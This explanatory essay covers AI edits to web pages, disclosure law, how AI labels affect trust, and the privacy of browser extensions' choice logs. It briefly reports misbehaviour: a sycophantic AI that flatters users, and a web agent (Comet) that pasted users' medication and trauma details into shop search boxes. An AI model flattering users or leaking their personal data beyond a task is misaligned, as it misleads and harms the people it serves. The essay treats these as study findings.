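When a page has no label, metadata or signature, the remaining option is to infer AI editing from the text. Most detectors give one verdict for a whole document. *MIXDETECT* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces a detector that gives every word two scores, one for how likely it is that AI edited the word and one for how large the edit was.

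To train the detector, the researchers aligned human texts with AI-edited versions and labelled each word in the edited version as kept, substituted or inserted. The trained detector needs only the text being checked, not the original, which a reader may be unable to get.

The detector located AI-edited words with an AUROC of 0.885. If someone picks one edited word and one unedited word at random, the detector gives the edited word the higher score 88.5% of the time, where guessing would manage 50%. (A lower figure of 0.769 from the same paper is for the reverse task of finding the passages that professional writers had changed in AI-generated text.)

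Within a single text, the detector's average precision was only 0.679, meaning that roughly a third of the words it ranked highest were false alarms. Some of the 0.885 may therefore come from telling heavily edited texts apart from untouched ones, which is easier than finding the edited words in one paragraph.

The detector was much better at distinguishing AI editing from human editing. The researchers tested it on 86 essays revised by their human writers, alongside versions edited by AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overall score averaged about 0.011 for the human drafts, both before and after revision, and 0.594 for the AI versions. The AI version scored higher in all 86 cases.

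None of this would help on the hotel page. The researchers gave deleted words no label because those words have no position in the edited text. Every word left in "Free cancellation until 10 June" is the hotel's own and would count as kept, so even a perfect detector, by the paper's definitions, would give the line a score of zero. It would have nothing to score where the room warning and the insurance box used to be.

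The detector might do better on a full rewording, such as "You can cancel free of charge until 10 June", although one short line provides little evidence. It still could not show whether the reader's extension or the hotel's marketing department had used the model. Bao and colleagues advise against relying on the scores alone for high-stakes decisions. A page tool that has kept a record of its edits can use that record to identify them.

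### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets the main rules on disclosure and began to apply on 2 August 2026. An amendment in July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems but kept the August date for new systems under Article 50. Systems on the market before August seem to have had until 2 December to start marking their output.

The article's second paragraph places that duty on providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must ensure that the output has a machine-readable mark and that software can detect it as artificial. The duty does not apply to the extent that a system only assists with "standard editing" or does not substantially alter the user's material or its meaning.

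Cutting the exception for prepaid rates changes what the hotel appears to promise, which is arguably a substantial change of meaning, even though shortening a sentence looks like standard editing. The provider can't tell in advance whether an edit will be substantial, because the same request to simplify a page may be harmless on one site and cause harm on another. A cautious provider might mark everything, and the labels would again cover too much.

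The fourth paragraph requires deployers, the organisations and people that use AI systems professionally, to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to Drupal's *[Meta] ai_disclosure*, a planning document for the labelling add-on, the text needs no label if a person has substantively reviewed it (a spell-check doesn't count) and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

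A hotel's cancellation terms are unlikely to count as a matter of public interest. A platform that automatically rewrites news headlines is much closer to what the paragraph describes, and it could hardly claim that an editor had reviewed each one. A reader who simplifies a page for private use is not a deployer under the Act and has no duty to disclose.

The European Commission published guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026. A voluntary code of practice covers marking and labelling, and according to Drupal it has about 190 signatories. Free official icons are also available, reading "AI", "AI GENERATED" and "AI MODIFIED". The "AI MODIFIED" icon would be accurate on the shortened cancellation line, but it wouldn't show that anything was missing.

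California's AI Transparency Act has also applied since 2 August 2026, after the state delayed it by seven months. It requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio those systems create, let users add a visible one, and offer a free detection tool. From January 2027, large social media, file-sharing and messaging platforms and search engines must also show users the provenance data in files. The act does not require companies to mark text.

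The three changes to the hotel page would plausibly fare as follows:

| Rule | Shortened cancellation line | Missing room warning | Hidden insurance box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50, marking by providers | Perhaps, if a model generated the new line and the lost exception counts as a change of meaning | Probably not, as there is no output to mark | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Article 50, disclosure by deployers | Probably not, as booking terms are not a matter of public interest | No | No |
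| EU code of practice | Only where Article 50 applies, and only for signatories | No | No |
| California's AI Transparency Act | No, as it does not cover text | No | No |

Even if Article 50 applies, the reader may never see a mark, because the article requires providers to add one that software can read but does not require browsers to display it. Consumer law on misleading omissions is a more promising way to address the missing exception and the £14 charge, at least when the hotel or a travel site made the change.

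These disclosure rules cover content that AI produces, while the costliest edits to the hotel page remove something. If a reader used Chrome's image tool to make the hotel's pool look bigger, both laws would probably require Google to mark the new picture. An extension that hid the ticked insurance box would not have to mark anything.

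## How marked and unmarked AI changes affect trust

The disclosure penalty is the drop in trust when people learn that AI was involved in a piece of work. It gives companies that reword web pages a reason to leave their changes unmarked wherever the law allows. Whether leaving them unmarked protects trust depends on what the reader is trusting and what happens if the reader finds out.

### The text, the site and the tool

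Researchers often define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. A reader who books a prepaid room because the page says "Free cancellation until 10 June" trusts that the sentence is accurate, that the hotel will honour it and that the extension has not changed it. A design can raise one of these kinds of trust and lower another. In the Aachen experiments, for example, people trusted a manipulative shop more when a tool hid the shop's tricks without telling them.

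The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarises an experiment in which AI labels on a news article lowered people's trust in its publisher but did not change how accurate or fair they thought the article was. Adding a list of the article's sources counteracted the loss of trust.

People can likewise trust a tool less but keep following its advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and a sycophantic AI system, one that flatters its users and agrees with them too readily. Warnings about the flattery slightly lowered several measures of trust in the system, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed people. A plain AI label made no detectable difference.

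### Changes that nobody notices

Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, tested unmarked edits in a preregistered experiment, which means that they published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data. They took six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020 and had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Gemma3:4b, rewrite each one with four different prompts:

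1. Refine the post.
2. Refine it to fit LinkedIn, without making it sound like AI.
3. Refine it to fit LinkedIn.
4. Refine it to fit LinkedIn and add one idea that it did not already contain.

Each of the 214 participants saw one original and three altered posts, all without labels, and rated the posts' trustworthiness and transparency on five-point scales. The researchers had expected the altered posts to score higher because they would be clearer. The difference was only 0.016 points for trustworthiness (95% confidence interval −0.093 to 0.125) and 0.013 for transparency (−0.113 to 0.139), so any average effect is probably very small.

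Participants then looked at the same posts again and judged whether a person had written each one without AI. They were right 49% of the time, or 56.5% excluding "don't know" answers. They correctly identified 67% of the originals but only 43% of the altered posts. Three quarters of the posts were altered, so someone who answered "AI" every time would have been right 75% of the time, but participants tended to assume a human author.

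An unnoticed edit can affect readers' trust only through the resulting text. If that text reads as well as the original, readers have no reason to trust the page or its author less. For example, a hotel guest on a prepaid rate would presumably trust a misleadingly shortened cancellation policy as much as the full one, and could lose the price of the room as a result. Trust ratings can't detect this harm because they measure how readers perceive a sentence, not whether it is true.

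The prompt that asked for an extra idea is a good example. It raised trustworthiness by 0.23 points and transparency by 0.24 compared with the plain "refine" prompt, more than any other prompt did. The model had invented the idea and no author had checked it, yet readers rated these posts as more transparent. (They did not rate them significantly higher than the human originals, except when Claude had done the rewriting.)

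*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) measured trust by how much money readers gave to writers. Participants wrote a paragraph on a political question, and a model produced another version from their opinion rating, their notes or the paragraph itself. These writers could then edit the model's version. In a later study, 802 readers, who were not told about the AI, received 20p in each round and decided how much of it to give to a paragraph's writer. The researchers tripled the gift, and the writer could return some of it. On average, readers gave 1.56p more to AI-assisted writers. The difference was 0.58p when the AI had changed how the writer came across only a little, and 2.49p when it had changed it a lot.

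Some of that extra trust may come from better prose, because the researchers' measure of distortion included welcome changes such as greater clarity, and the models changed weak writing most. But AI also made writers seem more extreme than their original text did, and most writers said they did not want this. Readers saw only one version of each paragraph, so they could not tell the improvements from the distortions.

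Neither experiment covers the hotel page's most serious problem, a missing condition. The altered LinkedIn posts were 42% longer on average than the originals, and a reader is more likely to notice an odd addition than an omission.

### The disclosure penalty

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) is the best-known evidence that disclosing AI use can reduce trust. In all 13 of its experiments, people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who did not disclose it. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), an article from the researchers' university. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Trust still fell when the disclosure was softened, for example by saying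 that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had checked it. The drop was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, attributes the loss of trust to what people expect of human work. Someone who admits to using AI seems to be working in an unusual way, which makes them look less committed to the job and, in turn, less authentic.

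A hotel manager who disclosed that AI had written an apology for a lost booking might well lose trust, because people expect sincerity and effort from other people. They don't expect either from a browser extension, so this explanation gives little reason to think that an extension would lose trust by marking its own edits.

Trust also depends on how much AI contributed and on the kind of writing. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, a University of Tokyo study by Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), 261 people in Japan read texts and rated their authors. They then learned what share of the text AI had generated or edited, from 0% to 100%, saw those sentences highlighted, and rated the author again. The higher the share, the further their opinion of the author fell. Trust fell more for letters and other personal messages than for descriptive writing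 such as news reports and instructions. Disclosing AI changes may therefore reduce trust more for a personal text such as a host's welcome note than for cancellation terms, which are closer to descriptive writing.

AI had written all the texts, and the researchers chose the highlighted sentences at random. One participant still had the impression that the AI's parts contained more technical terms, and praised the division of labour between AI and author. A mark can therefore change how people read a sentence even when that sentence is no different from those around it. Showing the original words beside the mark would at least let readers compare the wording. The study may overstate the penalty, because asking people the same questions immediately before and after a disclosure hints that their answers should change.

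The penalty looks smaller when people judge the text rather than its author. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) asked nearly 2,000 Americans to rate 16 headlines, half true and half false. Some rated the headlines' accuracy, and others rated how likely they were to share them. An AI label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, while a label calling a headline false lowered them by 9.33. The AI label had a similar effect on true and false headlines, and it also lowered ratings of human-written headlines.

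When the headlines had no labels, participants rated the AI's as slightly more accurate than the human-written ones for the same stories. A platform that retitles articles without telling readers, as Google has done, may therefore gain a little credibility.

In their second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi tested what readers think the label means. Different groups read different definitions before seeing the labelled headlines:

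| Definition of "AI-generated" | Effect of the label on ratings |
|---|---|
| None | Lower |
| A journalist wrote the article and AI improved its clarity and style | No significant effect |
| A journalist chose the topic and AI wrote a first draft | No significant effect |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | Lower |

People who were given no definition reacted much like those who had read that AI did everything. Altay and Gilardi conclude that readers assume full automation unless they learn otherwise. This is probably more a tendency than a rule, because in another study, described in PsyPost's *Readers struggle to understand AI’s role in news writing, study suggests*, most readers of AI bylines imagined people and AI working together.

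Other experiments have found no penalty for labeling content as AI-generated. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gave Americans AI-written arguments about public policies and attributed them to an expert AI model, a human expert or nobody. More than 1,500 people took part, and most believed the labels, but the labels made no difference to how persuasive the messages were (Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*). This suggests that labels may not make readers more cautious. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (Long, 2025) also found, in preliminary results from 997 people, that an AI byline had no significant effect on an article's credibility.

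### Labels that describe the AI's work

Altay and Gilardi's definitions suggest that a more informative label could avoid the penalty, but later studies are less encouraging. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues (2025) showed 1,500 Americans real health posts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Labels saying that AI had "edited" a post lowered its credibility about as much as labels saying that AI had "generated" it. Changing one word in a label may not be enough to correct readers' assumptions. Altay and Gilardi gave people a definition, asked them a question about it and then repeated it, which few websites could do.

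People who saw an AI label also learned less from the CDC posts, even though the posts themselves were the same. The paper reports a 17% loss, but this seems to be a fall in the odds of answering a question correctly. Participants got about 79% of the questions right on average, so a fall of that size would be about three percentage points.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) compared short and long labels on news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. The short label was one sentence, and the long one listed the stages at which the newsroom had used AI, stated that people had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. The researchers recruited 40 people but excluded six who missed or didn't read the label in at least one session, even though the instructions told everyone to read it.

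| | No label | One-line label | Detailed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.26 | 10.43 | 9.94 |
| Share of articles whose source people checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Share of sessions after which people would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Trust fell in lifestyle articles but hardly changed in political ones. Yet 22 of the 34 remaining participants preferred the detailed label. Of the 11 who preferred the short one, 8 suggested adding a way to open more detail, like a change summary with a short first line.

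The sample was small. Everyone also read the unlabelled articles first, so tiredness or familiarity could explain some of the differences. People checked sources mainly because a topic interested them, so more checking does not necessarily mean distrust.

The detailed label also didn't show readers which sentences AI had changed or whether a fact had gone missing. It used broad terms such as "language refinement" and "content structuring", so it was closer to a general notice about the newsroom than to a summary of edits. Nobody in these experiments saw a label that described a specific edit, such as "This line has lost the words 'except for prepaid rates'", so the results don't show whether that kind of detail would lower trust, or what readers would trust less.

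A vague notice may also make readers doubt unchanged lines, which is another reason to mark individual changes. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues presented the same human-written Airbnb profiles as written by people or by AI. The AI attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human-written and AI-written profiles. A hotel page with the notice "AI changed parts of this page" is also a mixture of human and AI writing.

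The stated reason for using AI can matter too. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said the images protected someone's privacy than when it said they saved money. The images still lowered trust in the publisher compared with photographs.

### Finding out later

In 2015, Eslami and colleagues studied how people react when they discover late that Facebook ranks and filters their news feed, though it does not rewrite the posts. They showed 40 users their own feed beside an unfiltered list of what their friends had posted. Twenty-five had not known that Facebook filtered the feed. Many of them were surprised and angry at first. Some had blamed their friends for the missing posts, believing the friends had chosen to leave them out.

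At a follow-up two to six months later, most participants were about as satisfied with Facebook as before. They also used it more actively and felt more in control. Although the comparison had brought bad news, it also let them see what they had been missing and do something about it. But the study had no comparison group, and unchanged satisfaction may partly reflect the lack of a good alternative to Facebook.

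A guest who never saw the exception for prepaid rates and is then refused a refund would probably blame the hotel, just as the friends were wrongly blamed. The hotel had stated its terms correctly, but it would lose the guest's trust because of an edit it did not make and may never discover.

Newer experiments compare disclosing AI use at the start with having it revealed later. In Schilke and Reimann's research, exposure by someone else lowered trust more than disclosure did. Long and colleagues showed participants CDC posts, then told one group that news reports had found the agency using AI for such posts and choosing not to disclose it. This group rated the CDC's trustworthiness half a point lower on a seven-point scale than people who had seen a label from the start. In Long's experiment on news articles, late disclosure of concealed AI use also lowered the credibility of the articles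 and their source, although the bylines shown at the start had made no significant difference.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of when people learn about a change. In the CDC experiment, for example, people learned late, from a third party, that the agency had deliberately kept quiet. A browser that let readers discover an edit themselves by pressing "Show original" might lose less trust than one whose hidden edits were reported in the news.

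### The case for leaving the label off

A company might reason as follows:

1. Labels lower trust.
2. Without a label, trust stays where it was.
3. More trust is better than less.
4. The company should therefore leave its changes unlabelled.

People who disclose their own use of AI are often trusted less. On texts, AI labels lower trust by a few percentage points or have no detectable effect. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann accept that disclosure may seem less suspect as AI becomes more common.

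An unmarked change preserves trust only if readers neither suspect nor discover it. Readers can become suspicious even without a label. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) studied 863 critical Amazon reviews of bestselling books and found that 4.4% alleged AI authorship. Some reviewers had concrete evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist, while others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing.

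Suppose that labeling an AI change lowers trust in a company by *c* points, that being exposed for not labeling it lowers trust by *c* + *d*, and that the chance of exposure is *p*. Silence then lowers trust by *p*(*c* + *d*) on average, which is less than the loss from labeling only if *p* is below *c* / (*c* + *d*). In the CDC experiment, *d* was 0.5. The paper is inconsistent about *c*. In one regression, disclosure lowered the agency's trustworthiness by 0.18 points, but according to the discussion, early disclosure had no effect on it. If *c* is 0.18, silence loses less trust only if the chance of exposure is below 0.18 / 0.68, or about 26%, and if *c* is zero, it never does.

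These numbers are only a rough guide because they come from a single experiment on one agency. But when a tool makes the same edit for thousands of guests, each of them could discover it, if only by reading the confirmation email. The formula also counts only the company's reputation and leaves out the guest's loss, which is the price of a room.

Readers are better off when their trust rises and falls with how reliable something is, so the weakest step in the argument is the claim that more trust is better. Suppose a tool shortens 100 lines on hotel pages, 90 of them harmlessly and 10 by cutting a condition that matters. Suppose also that a general AI label makes readers doubt one line in five at random, while a specific warning flags 8 of the 10 bad lines and 5 of the 90 good ones.

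| Design | Good lines that readers trust | Bad lines that readers trust | All lines that readers trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| General AI label | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Warning on lines that seem to have lost a condition | 85 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 87% |

Readers trust the tool that doesn't mark its changes the most, and it misleads the most people. The general label lowers trust in good and bad lines equally, so it prevents two mistakes but causes 18 needless doubts. Only the specific warning helps readers tell good lines from bad ones.

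Real AI labels seem to behave like the general label in the table, or worse. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, the label lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts. Lin and Zhang tested 433 people on posts about science and found that an AI label lowered the credibility of correct posts and raised that of false ones. According to The Debrief, the label warned readers that the content "was detected as being generated by AI", which was accurate because GPT-4 had generated every post. The paper on face evaluation notes that a source label gives the category an item belongs to, without providing evidence about the item itself.

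Specific warnings also have a weakness, because readers may take a missing warning as a sign of safety. When fact-checkers mark only some false stories, people tend to find the unmarked ones more believable, which researchers call the implied truth effect. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect for AI labels, but a warning about lost conditions is more like a fact-check. The two bad lines that the tool missed could therefore look safer than they would on a page with no warnings.

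The disclosure penalty is therefore a good reason to avoid vague labels, but a weak one for leaving AI use undisclosed. Readers also want more detail than vague labels give. In a survey cited by the Darden School of Business's *AI disclosure dilemma*, 87% of people wanted to know why reporters had used AI, and 92% wanted proof that a person had checked the result.

### When the reader asked for the change

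Most of these experiments concern people or organisations that used AI to produce something for others. How far they apply to the hotel page depends on who changed it.

| Who changed the page | Most relevant experiments | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel, rewording its own terms | Schilke and Reimann; Long and colleagues | Booking terms are less personal than most of the work tested |
| A search engine or travel site | Altay and Gilardi | The platform rewrites someone else's text, so readers may blame the wrong party |
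| The reader's own extension | Röttger and colleagues, on people who use AI to write | The user of a writing tool knows the original |

A reader who asked for a simpler page already knows that AI is involved and presumably wants it to be. A label disclosing this can't surprise them, and there is no author whose effort or sincerity it would make them doubt. The disclosure penalty should therefore be small, although none of these experiments tested this.

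People who ask for AI's help may be more likely to trust it too much. Röttger and colleagues found that writers edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs and preferred the AI's version to their own 63% of the time, even though it often changed how they came across in ways they said they disliked. In a follow-up with 669 writers, some saw a pop-up warning that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme, but it had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred it. Unlike readers of a silently altered hotel page, these writers could compare the AI's version with the one they had just written.

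The pop-up described a general tendency of AI without marking a specific sentence. InkSync's warnings appeared on particular edits and, together with the suggested searches, did lead people to accept fewer inaccurate edits. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the results favour putting the warning on the edit itself. A guest who had asked for a simpler page would probably get little help from a banner reading "AI can make mistakes", but a note beside the cancellation line could show them which words to read before paying.

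## Telling users whether their choices are recorded

When a guest restores the words "except for prepaid rates", the click also produces data indicating that the guest rejected one of the model's edits. The hotel page doesn't show what the extension does with that data, so the guest depends on the tool's maker to provide a notice or a log.

### What a page tool can record

A choice log is a stored record of what a user accepted, rejected, reverted or switched off. A tool that keeps one will often also store the text it read from the page, the user's instruction, and the old and new versions of each edit. On a booking page, the page text can include the guest's name and dates. Agentic browsers, which carry out tasks on websites for their users, already keep a similar record. According to *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026), their history holds the user's instructions, the agent's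 observations and its responses at each step.

A revert is usually more informative than an acceptance. Many readers leave an edit in place because they never noticed it, but undoing one takes a deliberate click. Zerhoudi and Granitzer (2026), in *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance*, show how a program can learn from such clicks. Their Firefox extension doesn't alter pages. It suggests next steps during a web search, and each time the user accepts or discards a suggestion, it updates its model with this rule:

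θ_new = θ_old + α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and π(a | s) is the probability it gives to action *a* in situation *s*. The gradient, ∇ log π, is the direction of change in θ that makes that action more likely. The feedback *f* is +1 for an accepted suggestion and −1 for a discarded one, and α, set at 0.01, keeps each change small. In a page tool, *s* might be a line of booking terms and *a* the removal of its last clause. If the user reverted that edit, the tool would become less likely to cut such a clause again.

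Eighteen people from a university used the search extension for three weeks. After learning from the first 80% of a person's actions, the model correctly predicted 38.7% of the rest, compared with 31.2% for the better of two general models. The model learned entirely on the user's own computer, and the user could switch off or clear the log. A tool can therefore adapt to a reader without sending the reader's choices to anyone.

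However, people sometimes switch to the original even when they are happy with the altered version. The person who filled in Swedish government forms switched back to check one word and was otherwise content with the translation. A tool that counted each of those switches as −1 would wrongly record them as complaints, so it should count only a decision to keep the original.

Users' choices can also have commercial value. Tweeks is a browser extension that turns a typed request into a lasting change to a website. In *Launch HN*, jmadeano, one of its founders, had no settled business model but suggested that if 80% of users made the same change to a site, the company could tell the site's owner and might charge for the insight. A commenter proposed recording every request, and whether people kept using the result, to produce reports on web trends.

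Such reports need not identify anyone, but the records they are based on might. A list of altered pages shows which pages the reader visited and why they wanted them changed. Someone who enlarges the text on every site may have poor sight, and a request to hide gambling advertisements or baby clothes could reveal something the person has told nobody.

### Where the page goes

What leaves the reader's device depends largely on where the model runs. With a local model, the page's text can stay on the reader's computer, but an extension that uses one can still upload its log of the reader's choices. Chrome 148 lets websites use Gemini Nano, a small model that runs inside the browser. According to *Living off the Local Model* (2026), Chrome downloads the model when a site first uses it. This requires a user action such as a click, but no further click is needed after that.

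Tweeks takes the second route, using a remote service. When someone requests a change, the extension captures the page and sends it to a model, which returns a fixed script. According to jmadeano, the script then runs on later visits without contacting the company's server. A tool that called a remote model on every visit would send the page each time.

The third route uses the reader's own key, a code that gives software access to the reader's account with an AI company. Website Modifier works this way. According to its Chrome Web Store listing, requests go straight from the browser to OpenAI, and the extension's maker collects no analytics and receives no copy. OpenAI still receives the page's text, through an account that the reader pays for. The listing also claims that altered pages exist only in the browser tab, although the extension can save them between sessions.

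| Route | What leaves the device to make the edit | Who learns of a revert |
|---|---|---|
| Local model | Nothing | Nobody else, unless the extension uploads its log |
| Developer's server | The page or part of it, and the instruction | The developer, if the extension reports it |
| Reader's own key | The same, sent to the model company | The model company, if a later request mentions it |

Local models are still uncommon in browser agents, a related kind of product. In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) tested eight popular agents and found that seven worked only with models on a company's servers.

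### Undo needs a record too

The extension couldn't promise to record nothing and still offer most kinds of undo, because it needs the hotel's original words to put them back. It can keep those words on the device and delete them when the tab closes. A tool that reapplies its edits on later visits, as the accessibility agent with its local model does, also has to store the edits.

An analytics log can be much smaller. To learn that readers often undo cuts to booking terms, the maker needs only a count of how often readers undo each kind of edit, not the page's text or address. Training needs the most data, because a model learns little from a reader's choice to keep or undo an edit without the original line, the instruction and the edit itself.

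If one log serves all three purposes, it will probably keep all the data needed for training, for as long as training needs it. The hotel's terms and the guest's dates could then stay on a server for years, even though undo needed them for only ten minutes. Separate stores avoid this and let the reader delete one without losing the others.

### What browser assistants send

The most detailed measurements are of assistants that summarise pages and answer questions about them. These assistants don't rewrite the page, but they need the same access to it. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) audited ten popular Chrome extensions of this kind. They tested each one on ten public websites and ten private ones, such as a health portal and an email account. On each site they asked for a summary and then asked a follow-up question, while a program decrypted and recorded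 the browser's traffic.

Nine of the ten extensions relied on their developers' servers to produce answers. The tenth, ChatGPT for Google, sent requests from the browser to the user's own ChatGPT account. None of the ten monitored ordinary scrolling and clicking, but some started automatically when the user ran a web search.

| Extension | What the researchers observed |
|---|---|
| Harpa | Collected the full DOM on all 20 sites, and sent page addresses to Mixpanel, an analytics company |
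| Merlin | Collected what the user typed into forms, including a social security number on a US tax site, and sent search queries to Google Analytics |
| MaxAI | Sent page addresses to Mixpanel |
| Perplexity | Sent the page's address to its own server, which fetched the public version |
| Wiseone | Asked for consent on each new website |

Merlin's behaviour would matter most on a booking form, where a guest types a name and perhaps a card number. Perplexity's method protects private pages, because the company's server can't log in to the user's account. But the method would be a poor fit for a page tool, since the server would fetch a fresh copy of the hotel page without the guest's dates and prices.

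HIPAA, the US health privacy law, binds health providers, insurers and their contractors. An extension that a patient installs is usually none of these, so the researchers' claim that collecting medical records clearly violates HIPAA is doubtful. A patient may therefore have less legal protection against the extension than against the hospital.

The audit also tested whether the assistants remembered users. The researchers gave each assistant five facts about an invented user, such as a home in Beverly Hills and a love of horses, and later asked about them in a new tab. When the facts had been given through web searches, four assistants showed that they had profiled the user on all five. Two of the four, Monica and Sider, also answered "yes" to some of the questions without having been given the facts, so part of their apparent memory may have been guesswork.

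### What makers state and what they do

Harpa stated on its Chrome Web Store page that "we do not collect or sell userdata", but the data label on the same page listed web history and website content among the things it collected. Perplexity declared on its label that it collected no data, although its extension sent page addresses to the company. A reader comparing the two labels would have correctly judged Perplexity to be more private, but neither maker's statements accurately described what its software sent.

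Surveys of what developers declare may therefore undercount data collection. According to tbreak, Incogni, a company that sells privacy services, examined 442 AI extensions for Chrome and reported in January 2026 that 52% collected user data and 31.4% collected website content.

A later study by the same group at the University of California, Davis, *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that 17 of 20 popular chatbots shared information with at least one outside company during a normal chat. Three sent the readable text of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, which replays users' sessions, according to PPC Land. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 chat platforms and found that 21 leaked conversation titles to trackers and nine leaked users' exact prompts.

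Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) examined nine AI chat services in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*. Six of them passed data from the conversation itself to trackers, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*. Zahn explains in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* that rejecting cookies only partly prevented this.

The leaks come from ordinary tracking scripts rather than from the models. These services don't alter web pages, but a tool that does could easily have the same problem. If its maker put a tracking script on the screen where readers review past edits, an entry titled "Prepaid room, fertility clinic visit" could reach an advertising company even if a local model made the edit.

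AI browsers give users finer controls than most of these extensions do. BGR's *AI Web Browsers Are Spying On You* summarises OpenAI's statements about what its Atlas browser remembers from pages, how users can block it from seeing a page and how they can delete its memories. When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, it also said it would not train models on the pages people visited unless they opted in. OpenAI thus treats reading, remembering and training separately, but a user who undid an edit would still have to work out which of the three covered the undo.

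Ukani and colleagues tested eight browser agents, four of which saved some browsing state, such as cookies, from one session to the next. Three of the four told their users about this. The fourth, Director, did not tell its users and gave them no way to delete the saved state.

An AI tool can also disclose personal information to other websites, which a statement about a company's own servers might not cover. *SPILLage* (2026) tested three commercial web agents on ten shopping requests full of personal details. On several occasions Perplexity's Comet pasted large parts of the conversation, including details of medication and past trauma, into shops' search boxes, but Atlas and Brave's agent did not. A page tool that kept a long history of instructions could make the same mistake if its model could also fill in forms.

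### Four kinds of notice

A permanent sign, such as "Processed on this device", takes up little space and never interrupts, but readers may take it to mean more than it does. The model could run on the device while the extension uploaded every revert. People misunderstand browsers' private modes in a similar way. These modes mainly stop the browser from keeping a local history. In 2018 Wu and colleagues showed 460 people one of 13 explanations of private browsing, most of them taken from real browsers. The explanations failed to correct most of the misconceptions tested, including the belief that private mode stops websites from tracking their visitors. A safer sign, if both sentences are true, would be "The model runs on this device. Your choices are not sent."

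A notice about recording can appear when the reader accepts or reverts an edit. It can identify the exact edit, but it interrupts what the reader is trying to do, such as book a room.

Readers can open a log when they want to know what has been recorded and ignore it otherwise. *AudAgent* (2025) presents a design that does more than list past choices. It inspects the traffic between an AI agent, the model and outside tools, shows the user the data live, and checks that data against the privacy policy. Such a view could have shown that Harpa's behaviour differed from its promise. A "delete" button in the log needs an accurate label, because clearing the copy on the computer may leave another on a server. Vekaria and colleagues deleted the assistants' history between tests but couldn't tell whether the servers had erased it too.

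There should be separate switches for altering pages and recording choices, so that a reader who needs larger text can have it without having their choices recorded. The recording switch should also show whether employees may read the records. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) added human review to their initial list of privacy controls after checking the settings of 30 AI products.

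Whichever design a maker chooses, the notice telling users whether their choices are recorded should, like change summaries, be based on a record of what the software sent, not on the model's own account.

### Whether people read short notices

Few people read privacy policies. In 2018 Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network, and 74% skipped its policy. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour to read.

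Privacy policies are easier to use when they are shorter and more regular in format. In a 2010 experiment with 764 people, Kelley and colleagues compared full policies with standardised tables and short summaries. People who had the standardised versions found information faster and answered questions about it more accurately. However, the researchers had asked them to look for the information, and a hotel's website does not ask its visitors to do that.

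The timing of a notice also affects how well people remember it. In 2015 Balebako and colleagues showed people a privacy notice for a quiz app at different points and later tested their recall. People remembered more when the notice appeared while they were using the app than when it appeared in the app store. This is a reason to tell the guest about the log when they restore the cancellation line, as well as when the extension is first installed. But people who remember a notice may not act on it, and an app that shows one notice interrupts them far less than a page tool that could show one for every edit.

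### A notice for the hotel page

Suppose that the extension sent the hotel page to a company's server, where a model shortened the cancellation line, and that the guest has just restored the full version. The notice could open inside the change summary, so that it doesn't add another pop-up:

> **You restored the hotel's line on cancellation.**
>
> **Kept on this computer:** both versions of the line, until you close this tab. *Delete now*
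>
> **Sent at 14:02:** the text of this page, without your form entries, to ExampleCo, whose model shortened it. *See what was sent*
>
> **Not sent:** your choice to restore the line. *Share choices like this: off*

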